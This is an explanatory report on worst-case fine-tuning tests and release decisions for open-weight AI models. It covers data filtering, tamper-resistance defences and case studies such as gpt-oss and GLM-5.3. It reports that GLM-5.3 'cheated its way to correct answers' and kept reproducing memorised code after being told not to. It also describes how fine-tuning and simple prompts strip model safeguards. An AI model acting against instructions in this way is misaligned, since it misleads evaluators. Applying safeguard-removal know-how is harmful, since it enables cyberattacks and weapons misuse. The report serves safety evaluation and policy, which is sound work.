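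Merely postponing the launch also wastes the extra time, because it gives software makers no way to find out what to fix. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI instead let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Even then, a small hospital with no security staff may not install the patches. Thinking Machines adds that the stages of a release must move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

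Delaying a release helps defenders less against biological threats than against software attacks, because screening orders for dangerous DNA and preparing vaccines take much longer than patching software and depend on many companies and governments. A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile if it allows more thorough testing, but it is unlikely to make the world ready for a model that could help people create a pathogen.

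### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous by filtering hazardous documents out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on filtered text and one on unfiltered text to see what the filter changed.

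The filter first searched every document for terms on a list drawn from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then judge whether a flagged document was about a dangerous subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

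To be cautious, the team removed every flagged document in the main phase of training, 8.42% of the total. For a shorter final phase on selected text, it compared two approaches. One again removed every flagged document (9.36%), while the other used the small model to identify harmless ones and keep them, so only 4.96% were removed.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering training data with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% on the four-option questions by always picking the longest answer. On a version that presented each answer without the others, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

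The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology papers of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the other methods.

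This is the best result so far for a protection that has to keep working after the model is downloaded, but 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable training material (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues think getting that material may be the real obstacle. The papers and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous instructions should be harder to put together, though nobody has measured how much harder.

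Filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, reduced this ability. But no combination of defences tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who has the right document may not need the model. A novice might still need help understanding it.

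Filtering training data works better for factual knowledge than for behaviour. A model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request, and removing toxic text has not reliably prevented either. Hacking knowledge may also be difficult to filter out, because attackers and defenders rely on much of the same information. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Does filtering hold up in later studies?

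Later work has made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, took about 7,000 times as much training computation as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents, it took about 30 times as much. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which answers the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

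Larger models lost more from filtering than smaller ones in this study. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, found the same in models that analyse proteins instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

Even larger losses of ability can be cheap to repair. Fine-tuning the largest protein model, which has three billion parameters, on the missing sequences restored the ability for at most $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. But most protein sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find the data.

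In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the stand-in, but their results offer less hope that size alone will help. Their filtered language models needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. That number did not grow between models of 113 million and one billion parameters. They then added a second measure, pushing the model at regular intervals during training to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At one billion parameters, this raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens.

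Even after a twentyfold increase, 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what that model saw during its original training, assuming roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Predicting medical text is also different from answering medical questions, and the doubly protected model scored lower than the filtered one on those questions throughout the attack. The approach looks promising, but nobody has shown that it works at the scale of a leading model.

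A developer that wants to remove an ability from its open release but keep it for trusted customers could use the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The method adds small modules to a model and trains each mainly on one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Deleting a module left a model much like one trained on filtered data. A company could therefore host the complete model and publish a version without the modules, without paying for two training runs. The results held for models of up to five billion parameters, and the reduced models resisted a short round of fine-tuning about as well as those trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues expect a longer attack to recover some of the ability.

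OpenAI's attempt to reduce the biology in gpt-oss's training data had no clear effect, which is a reason for caution about filtering. None of the other studies tested a leading model or measured real help with a weapon. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines lists whether filtering reduces such help among the questions it wants researchers to answer, and offers up to $50,000 in credits for its fine-tuning service.

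### Defences added after training

Once a model has been trained, adjusting its weights so that harmful fine-tuning fails is much cheaper than filtering the data and training again. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen of them. Some are designed to keep harmful training from making progress, while others are designed to make it ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

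All fifteen defences prepare the model for a limited attack, such as a short burst of training or a small change to the weights. An attacker can train past that limit, which helps explain why the defences lost most of their protection in the experiments. After the most aggressive training, all six defended versions of one Llama model were almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. Only one defence held, on a single model, and it had already cut that model's score on general tests from 0.66 to 0.43 before any attack.

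A broader comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind removed most of the refusals and left general ability largely intact.

Methods such as circuit breaking can still be worth adding. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking made filtered models harder to manipulate through prompts, the method most people would try. But a developer should not count them as protection when estimating the residual risk from someone who can fine-tune the model.

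### Why a changed model needs a new test

If a developer filters the data and trains again, the old worst-case score is not a reliable guide to the new model, because it was measured on different weights. The filter may have missed important documents, or the new model may infer some of the missing facts from related material that remained.

The new test should also include attacks aimed at the change. In the earlier invented example, Model A scored 58 after worst-case fine-tuning, with an error of 4 points and a limit of 60. Suppose the developer retrains it on filtered data, repeats the same attack and gets 45, which is under the limit even with the error added. The testers then fine-tune the new model on the documents that the filter removed, and it scores 57, or 61 with the error added, so it fails. Whether the change helped now depends on how easily an attacker could collect those documents,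 and the developer has to judge this from other evidence.

Testers should also give the model relevant papers and a search tool, since filtering training data does little to stop a model from using information it is given or can look up. They need new questions too, because a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same safety test may end up with one that answers those questions badly but is still dangerous.

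### Publishing a smaller or older model

A developer whose best model fails worst-case fine-tuning tests could release the weights of a weaker model and offer the stronger one only as a hosted service. This protection lasts after download, provided that fine-tuning can't bring the weaker model up to the level of the stronger one. This approach also keeps many of the benefits of open release, because researchers and small companies can often do useful work with a model that isn't the best available.

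A smaller model is not necessarily less dangerous, however, so it needs its own worst-case test. Inkling-Small, for example, is nearly as capable as Inkling and easier to run. If the danger comes from particular documents, a small model trained on them may contain more knowledge of a hazardous subject than a large one that was not.

If a developer has hosted an older model for a year, it knows how people tried to misuse the model, and defenders have had time to adapt. Other downloadable models may also have overtaken it, which lowers the marginal risk of release but doesn't bring the model below the capability threshold.

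### Licences and companion tools

A licence can forbid users to build weapons or break into computers with the model. A clear rule also gives hosting sites a reason to take down a version that breaks it. But, as with DeepSeek's terms, a licence won't deter someone preparing a biological attack, who is already risking far worse than a claim for breach of licence. To enforce the licence, the developer would also have to find out who was using a private copy. Tse and colleagues note that licence restrictions often disappear when people modify a model and upload the result, so later users may never see them.

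Techniques for tracing a modified model back to its original could make licences easier to enforce. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, or compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. Both methods can fail if someone tries to defeat them, and both require investigators to have the suspect model or its output.

Companion tools have a similar weakness, because a determined attacker can leave them out. A developer can publish a guard model, which checks requests and answers for dangerous content, alongside the main one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which it fine-tuned from gpt-oss, can do this using rules that the user writes. Such tools prevent accidents and discourage unskilled abusers, but they don't support the claim that a model is safe in an attacker's hands.

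### Matching the response to the result

The right response depends on what the test found, and for some results only keeping the weights private will do.

| Result | Response that could plausibly help | What remains after download |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals reveals dangerous biological knowledge | Retrain on filtered data and repeat the worst-case test | Missing knowledge, until someone finds the material and trains it back in |
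| The model is unusually good at finding software flaws | Give software makers early access and publish when patches are in use | The patches |
| The model becomes dangerous when someone supplies the right documents | Host it with filters and monitoring | Nothing, so the weights should stay private |
| The score is below the threshold but inside the safety margin | Host it while independent teams try other attacks | A better estimate of the risk, but the same model |
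| The largest model fails and a smaller one passes its own test | Publish the smaller one and host the larger | The smaller model's limits, if fine-tuning can't overcome them |
| Ordinary users get harmful answers by accident | Train better refusals and ship a guard model | Protection for people who leave both in place |
| The model exceeds the threshold, but so does one already online | Help defenders directly, and keep the weights private if they would add to the danger | Any defences that people have built |

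## Have worst-case results ever delayed or changed an open-weight launch?

There is no clear public case of a developer delaying, changing or cancelling an open-weight launch because of a worst-case fine-tuning result. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss to run safety tests, and released it once the results had reassured the company. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at hacking, but the published evidence of that ability comes from tests of the ordinary model, not a version retrained to be dangerous.

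| Launch | Reason given at the time | Test behind the decision | Change to the model | Worst-case fine-tuning result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: four sizes over nine months in 2019 | Time to study risks and benefits | Studies of misuse, including outside fine-tuning | None known | Available, but did not stop the release |
| WizardLM-2: published and withdrawn in April 2024 | The team had skipped a required toxicity test | None; the missing test was the problem | None known | Absent |
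| Evo 2: published in February 2025 | Precaution against misuse in biology | None known; the decision came before training | Training data without certain viruses | Absent |
| gpt-oss: first postponement, 10 June 2025 | An unexpected research advance | None named | Not disclosed | Absent |
| gpt-oss: second postponement, 11 July 2025; released 5 August | More safety tests and a review of high-risk areas | Safety tests that included worst-case fine-tuning | None known | The wish to test probably contributed; no sign that a bad result did |
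| Kimi K3: hosted 16 July 2026, weights 27 July | No safety reason known | Governments tested the hosted version in the interval | None known | Absent |
| GLM-5.3: announced 14 August 2026, weights by 28 August | Hacking ability that created risks as well as benefits | Hacking tests of the ordinary model | Training to refuse malicious tasks, details unpublished | None published |

### OpenAI's two postponements of gpt-oss

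OpenAI planned for modified versions of gpt-oss before it had finished the model. Announcing the project on 31 March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said the company would apply its usual safety policy and do extra work because people would modify the model after release. Some form of fine-tuning test was a natural part of that work, months before there were any results.

The first postponement apparently had nothing to do with safety. On 10 June, Altman wrote on X, without mentioning any test, that the model would arrive later in the summer instead of in June because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time.

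On 11 July, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was delaying the model's launch, which had been planned for the following week. "We need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," he wrote, without giving a new date. He added that weights can't be pulled back once they are out and that this was new for OpenAI. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, praised its abilities but said the company wanted to be proud of it "along every axis". OpenAI published the weights 25 days later, on 5 August.

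The known order of the work fits the simpler reading of Altman's words, that OpenAI delayed the launch in order to test. A company that had just seen an alarming result might have used the same words, though, since "additional" tests imply earlier ones. METR and the other reviewers commented on a draft and on a trial run with o4-mini before OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. There were 16 full working days between Altman's post and the launch, so the review could have fitted into the delay, although this doesn't prove that it did.

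OpenAI's biology comparison includes two rival models, Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI published on the day of Altman's post, and Qwen3 Thinking, which Alibaba published on 25 July. OpenAI was therefore still adding evidence late in July.

The argument that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download therefore became stronger during the delay, whether or not gpt-oss became any safer. Nothing suggests that OpenAI waited for this reason.

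The published accounts describe improvements to the tests, such as the corrected version of ProtocolQA, but no change to the weights in response to a score. The worst-case study therefore probably contributed to the delay because it took time, and its results then contributed to the decision to release. To show that a bad result caused the delay, OpenAI would have to publish a score dated before 11 July that crossed its threshold and explain how it responded.

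### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. Until then, only selected security partners would get access, in controlled settings. In its launch post, Z.ai said it was staging the release because the model's abilities could help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks", as quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article reprinted by ChinaTechNews.

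In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. The card includes three hacking tests:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in software, % | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
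| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack on the JavaScript engine in Chrome, % | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 improved far more at building attacks than at finding flaws. On CyberGym, it was 1.2 points ahead of DeepSeek's latest open-weight model, which scored 83.3. On ExploitBench, it was 22 points ahead of Kimi K3. A developer that looked only at CyberGym could have said that GLM-5.3 added almost nothing to what people could already download, but it would have concluded the opposite from the other two tests.

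The closed models' ExploitGym results are less comparable than they appear in the table. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, points out that the two-hour limit is not clock time, because Z.ai adjusted it for each model's speed. Z.ai also lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models it ran on this test, so the figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably come from elsewhere.

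Z.ai's card has no capability threshold, and Z.ai doesn't say which score prompted the hold. It doesn't report testing a version with refusals removed or one trained further for attacks, or testing how well its safeguards worked. Z.ai may have run such tests privately. Three months later, Z.ai and Concordia AI co-wrote the framework that describes adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release, but the GLM-5.3 card doesn't show that Z.ai took that step.

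The company's heading for this part of the card, "Emergent Cyber Capability", also needs qualification, because Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that the designers intended the model's skill at finding flaws, but that its skill at exploiting them grew beyond their aims. That makes the hold a response to a partly unplanned result of deliberate training.

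### What Z.ai strengthened before release

According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said at launch that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once it published the weights.

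It is unclear how much of this work took place during the hold. The protections already appear in reports from launch weekend, and Z.ai doesn't explain in the model card what it changed afterwards. The card includes no refusal rates from before and after, so nobody outside the company can measure the effect.

The outside testing is better documented, though most of it seems to have come before the announcement. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in trials that found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. It describes more than 1,000 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios reports that Z.ai called more than 1,000 critical or high. The trials measured what the model could do for a cooperative security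 expert, so they don't show what an attacker could get from the weights by retraining them.

Z.ai also changed the licence. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, but noze found an extra condition in GLM-5.3's. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The review could make a few very large hosts adopt better guardrails and give Z.ai some commercial leverage over them. The condition has no practical effect on someone attacking networks from a private machine. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, published at about the same time, has the ordinary MIT licence.

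Accounts differ on when the hold ended, possibly because Z.ai created the download page before opening it to everyone. noze dates the full model's weights to 25 August, three days early, while Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, says they have been on Hugging Face since 28 August. If the earlier date is right, the hold lasted eleven days, the same as the gap between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot is not known to have given a safety reason for that gap. Z.ai had also not announced an earlier date and then missed it, so it is hard to know how much sooner it would have published without the hold.

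### GLM-5.3 as an unplanned test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai published no worst-case test of GLM-5.3, but the model provides some evidence about worst-case fine-tuning. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the initial pass over huge amounts of text. DeepLearning.AI describes GLM-5.3 as a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2.

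Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, which CAISI had assessed as the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026. By mid-August, further training had more than doubled its ExploitBench score and more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks it solved within the two-hour limit. The original model's scores therefore greatly understated how capable someone could make it with more training.

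OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss had suggested the opposite, since training the model on hacking challenges made no measurable difference to its score. Z.ai's training was much broader. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai used AI agents to build practice environments because its developers couldn't make enough, and a separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable. The training also included long software-engineering tasks, which may have improved the persistence and planning that hacking needs. Wallace and colleagues had attributed many of gpt-oss's failures to weaknesses in skills like these.

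The two cases are not a controlled comparison, since GLM-5.3 is a much larger and newer model. Few attackers could repeat Z.ai's work, but the strongest attacker in the framework Z.ai helped write has a developer's resources, and Z.ai showed what those resources could do. A tester who had trained GLM-5.2 only briefly on hacking exercises would probably have missed most of this increase.

CAISI did not test for it either. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, it measured whether the safeguards could withstand manipulation through prompts, and noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway.

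### What outside testers found after the release

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the later of the two release dates. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic published on 29 September, quotes CAISI as calling the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight" one. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits commercially when open-weight models look dangerous. It also has an unusually good basis for comparison, because in April it restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview over the same kind of ability.

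Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the simulated test. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers conclude that Z.ai released the model without meaningful protection against misuse and that this significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

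The comparison with Claude fairly describes what each company's users can get. It is less useful for judging how carefully Z.ai prepared the weights, because a hosted Claude model can have guardrails that no developer could build into downloadable weights. Better refusals might still have lowered the bypass rate for casual users.

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports the capability results from Anthropic's study. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). The difference of 1.5 percentage points is too small to rank the two models, because its standard error would be about 2.3 points even if all the attempts were independent. On 100 harder tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic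 regards the rise from zero as crossing a threshold. Four successes in 100 would be weak evidence for this alone, but the ExploitBench result supports it.

The 12.2% is much lower than the 54.4% in Z.ai's card because Anthropic counted only finished exploits. Z.ai's score also gives credit for each stage on the way to an attack, such as crashing the program, and combines the best results of several attempts. Partial credit can also make Kimi K3's score of 32% sound more alarming than it is. UK AISI and CAISI found that it didn't achieve full control of the target on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. With GLM-5.3, an open-weight model could finish some of these attacks.

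Anthropic also ran a less formal trial, in which one researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. All the tests took place on isolated systems.

GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, may matter more than the full model. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's article, Anthropic found that Flash assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. By noze's count, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times by 2 September, compared with 94,000 for the full model. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gives no separate hacking scores for Flash.

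A month later, the security company Irregular reported results on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It tested the officially released weights, which should have included any refusal training that Z.ai added during the hold. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attacks and completed three at least once. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model.

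In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts they examined, and the model kept reproducing this code even after they told it not to. A test built on familiar software can therefore exaggerate how well a model would find flaws in software it has never seen. This might apply to CyberGym, which consists of known vulnerabilities, but it would not explain the results of the simulated network attacks.

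Japan's AI Safety Institute published another assessment on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, consistent with Z.ai's own figures.

### What the hold achieved

Z.ai's hold gave defenders about two weeks, which was probably too short for most of them to use. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which had given them a five-month head start when GLM-5.3 appeared. Z.ai's partners had already reported many flaws by the launch, so some patching could begin earlier, but no one has published a count of how many users were protected by the time the weights came out.

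With the announcement, Z.ai also opened a site for disclosing vulnerabilities and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. These services help defenders whether or not the weights are public, and they can continue after the release. An engineer at a small project may gain more from a free scan than from two extra weeks before the release.

Early access may also have been less restricted than the first reports suggested, since people other than the chosen partners could try some version of the model. DeepLearning.AI lists subscriptions and prices for hosted access to GLM-5.3 while the weights were still pending. It also reports that Flash had been available as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service for using many companies' models, before Z.ai confirmed what it was. Hosted access still let the provider apply filters and cut people off, which it couldn't do once people had downloaded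 the weights.

The published evidence suggests that the refusals remained weak. Irregular's model attempted every attack, and Anthropic's testers got past the safeguards most of the time. By the end of September, versions without safeguards were circulating online, according to Le Fil IA. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200, compared with the tens of dollars mentioned earlier for other models. That would not stop a criminal group, and once one person has paid it, others can copy the result.

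Some observers think the danger was smaller than Anthropic's findings imply. Cornelißen expects the release to lower the barrier for attackers less than headlines suggest, because even the most compressed version of the full model takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford suitable hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. This is a good point about casual attackers using the full model, but it is weaker for people whom a provider would block and for Flash, which needs less hardware.

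Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against an immediate wave of obvious ones, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and some intrusions remain hidden for months. Five or six weeks is also a short time to judge weights that will stay online for years.

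The hold may have had more influence on other developers than on attackers. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety grounds for delaying open weights. Cornelißen considered the decision to delay more newsworthy than anything Z.ai could be shown to have done in those two weeks. By December, DeepSeek had published its own policy that allowed staged release. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek was following Z.ai's example, though a company may find it easier to hold back weights after a rival has done so without obvious commercial damage.

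### Other launches that changed

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows that bad test results published between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights don't necessarily change the developer's plans. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the hosted launch and four days before the weights. They found that the safeguards did not prevent attempts at offensive hacking, but Moonshot released the weights anyway. The result could have been worse, since Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. However, the governments had tested only the hosted model, and a retrained one might have got further.

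Microsoft's WizardLM-2 is the best-known example of a developer trying to reverse a release. Its research team published the models on 15 April 2024 and took them down within about a day. The team apologised and said it had accidentally missed a required test for toxicity (abusive or offensive output). By then other people had copied the weights, and they uploaded them again elsewhere. The missed test concerned the models' ordinary behaviour, and nobody reported a dangerous fine-tuning result.

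The Arc Institute and its partners left some viral genomes out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, for safety reasons. The excluded viruses infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, and the team wanted the model to be worse at working with their genomes. The team did this as a precaution, not in response to a worst-case score, and published the weights in February 2025. As the protein-model experiments described earlier showed, fine-tuning can restore this kind of missing ability with little compute when the sequences are public.

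In two other possible cases, there is no clear evidence that a worst-case result affected a release. Thinking Machines published Inkling-Small 15 days after Inkling, but it reached the same safety conclusion about both models and reported no bad result that would explain the interval. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a July 2025 letter that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He named no model that had failed a test, and Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best models closed.

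### How often developers report the test

Worst-case results rarely change a launch, perhaps because developers rarely run the tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model with a reported worst-case test, gpt-oss. Their count predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and it doesn't cover anything Nvidia, Google, Alibaba or Mistral may have reported about later models.

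GLM-5.3 would have been a good candidate for such a report. Z.ai had said publicly that the model's hacking ability was a reason for caution, and it had delayed releasing the weights. Yet the model card has 16 rows of benchmark scores, including three for hacking but none for safety. The footnotes include details of how Z.ai stopped the model from cheating on CyberGym and which websites it could reach during the test, but no information on whether anyone tried to remove its refusals.

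Government testers have filled only part of this gap. The published assessment of Kimi K3 contains no fine-tuning test, and outsiders couldn't have run one without Moonshot's help before the weights were released on 27 July. Outsiders can run these tests after a release, but that is too late to affect the launch. Thinking Machines' study of Inkling is the closest recent example of a fine-tuning test by a developer, although it mainly involved removing refusals.

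When a developer doesn't publish worst-case test results, nobody outside the company can tell whether those results affected a release decision. The developer may still have run the test. Companies leave out results that might help attackers or embarrass them, and model cards often focus more on explaining how to use a model than on assessing its safety.

### Why failed tests are hard to see

Developers have little reason to publish a test that stops a launch. If a company has never announced a model, it can shelve the weights without telling anyone, or retrain the model and publish only the final scores. Even when outsiders know about a cancelled release, as with OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Astra, they depend on the company to explain why.

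A hypothetical example shows how much selective publication could distort the record. Suppose twelve developers each run a worst-case test. Four get alarming results and keep their weights private without disclosing the tests. The other eight get reassuring results and release their models, and three of them publish their tests. A reader who searches for examples will find three tests, all followed by releases, and may conclude that these tests never stop a launch, even though they stopped four of the twelve.

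But the same reader would find the same three examples if only three developers had ever run the test and all had passed. Readers can't tell from the public record which of these situations is the real one. There is very little to estimate from, because gpt-oss is the main published example and Inkling is a partial one.

Some biases work in the other direction. A company that says its model is still too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. Z.ai announced its hold on the same day as its benchmark scores and its new scanning service. Altman's post does not make clear whether OpenAI spent the whole delay on safety work or also needed the time to finish the product. Delays that companies attribute to safety are therefore probably easier to find than cancellations, and some may have had other causes.

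Confidentiality adds to the problem, because an evaluator bound by an agreement like METR's with OpenAI might find a serious danger in an unreleased model and be unable to report it publicly. The EU Code may not correct this. A developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, so there may be no report for a model that never reaches the market. DeepSeek's promised model cards will similarly cover only the models it publishes.

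Medical researchers face a similar problem when companies publish successful drug trials but not failed ones. They reduce it by registering trials before the results are known. Developers could register worst-case tests in the same way, giving an independent body the date, the assumed attacker and the result that would block release. The body could keep the model's name and any dangerous details confidential, and publish only how many tests began, how many ended in a release and how many led the developer to change its plans.
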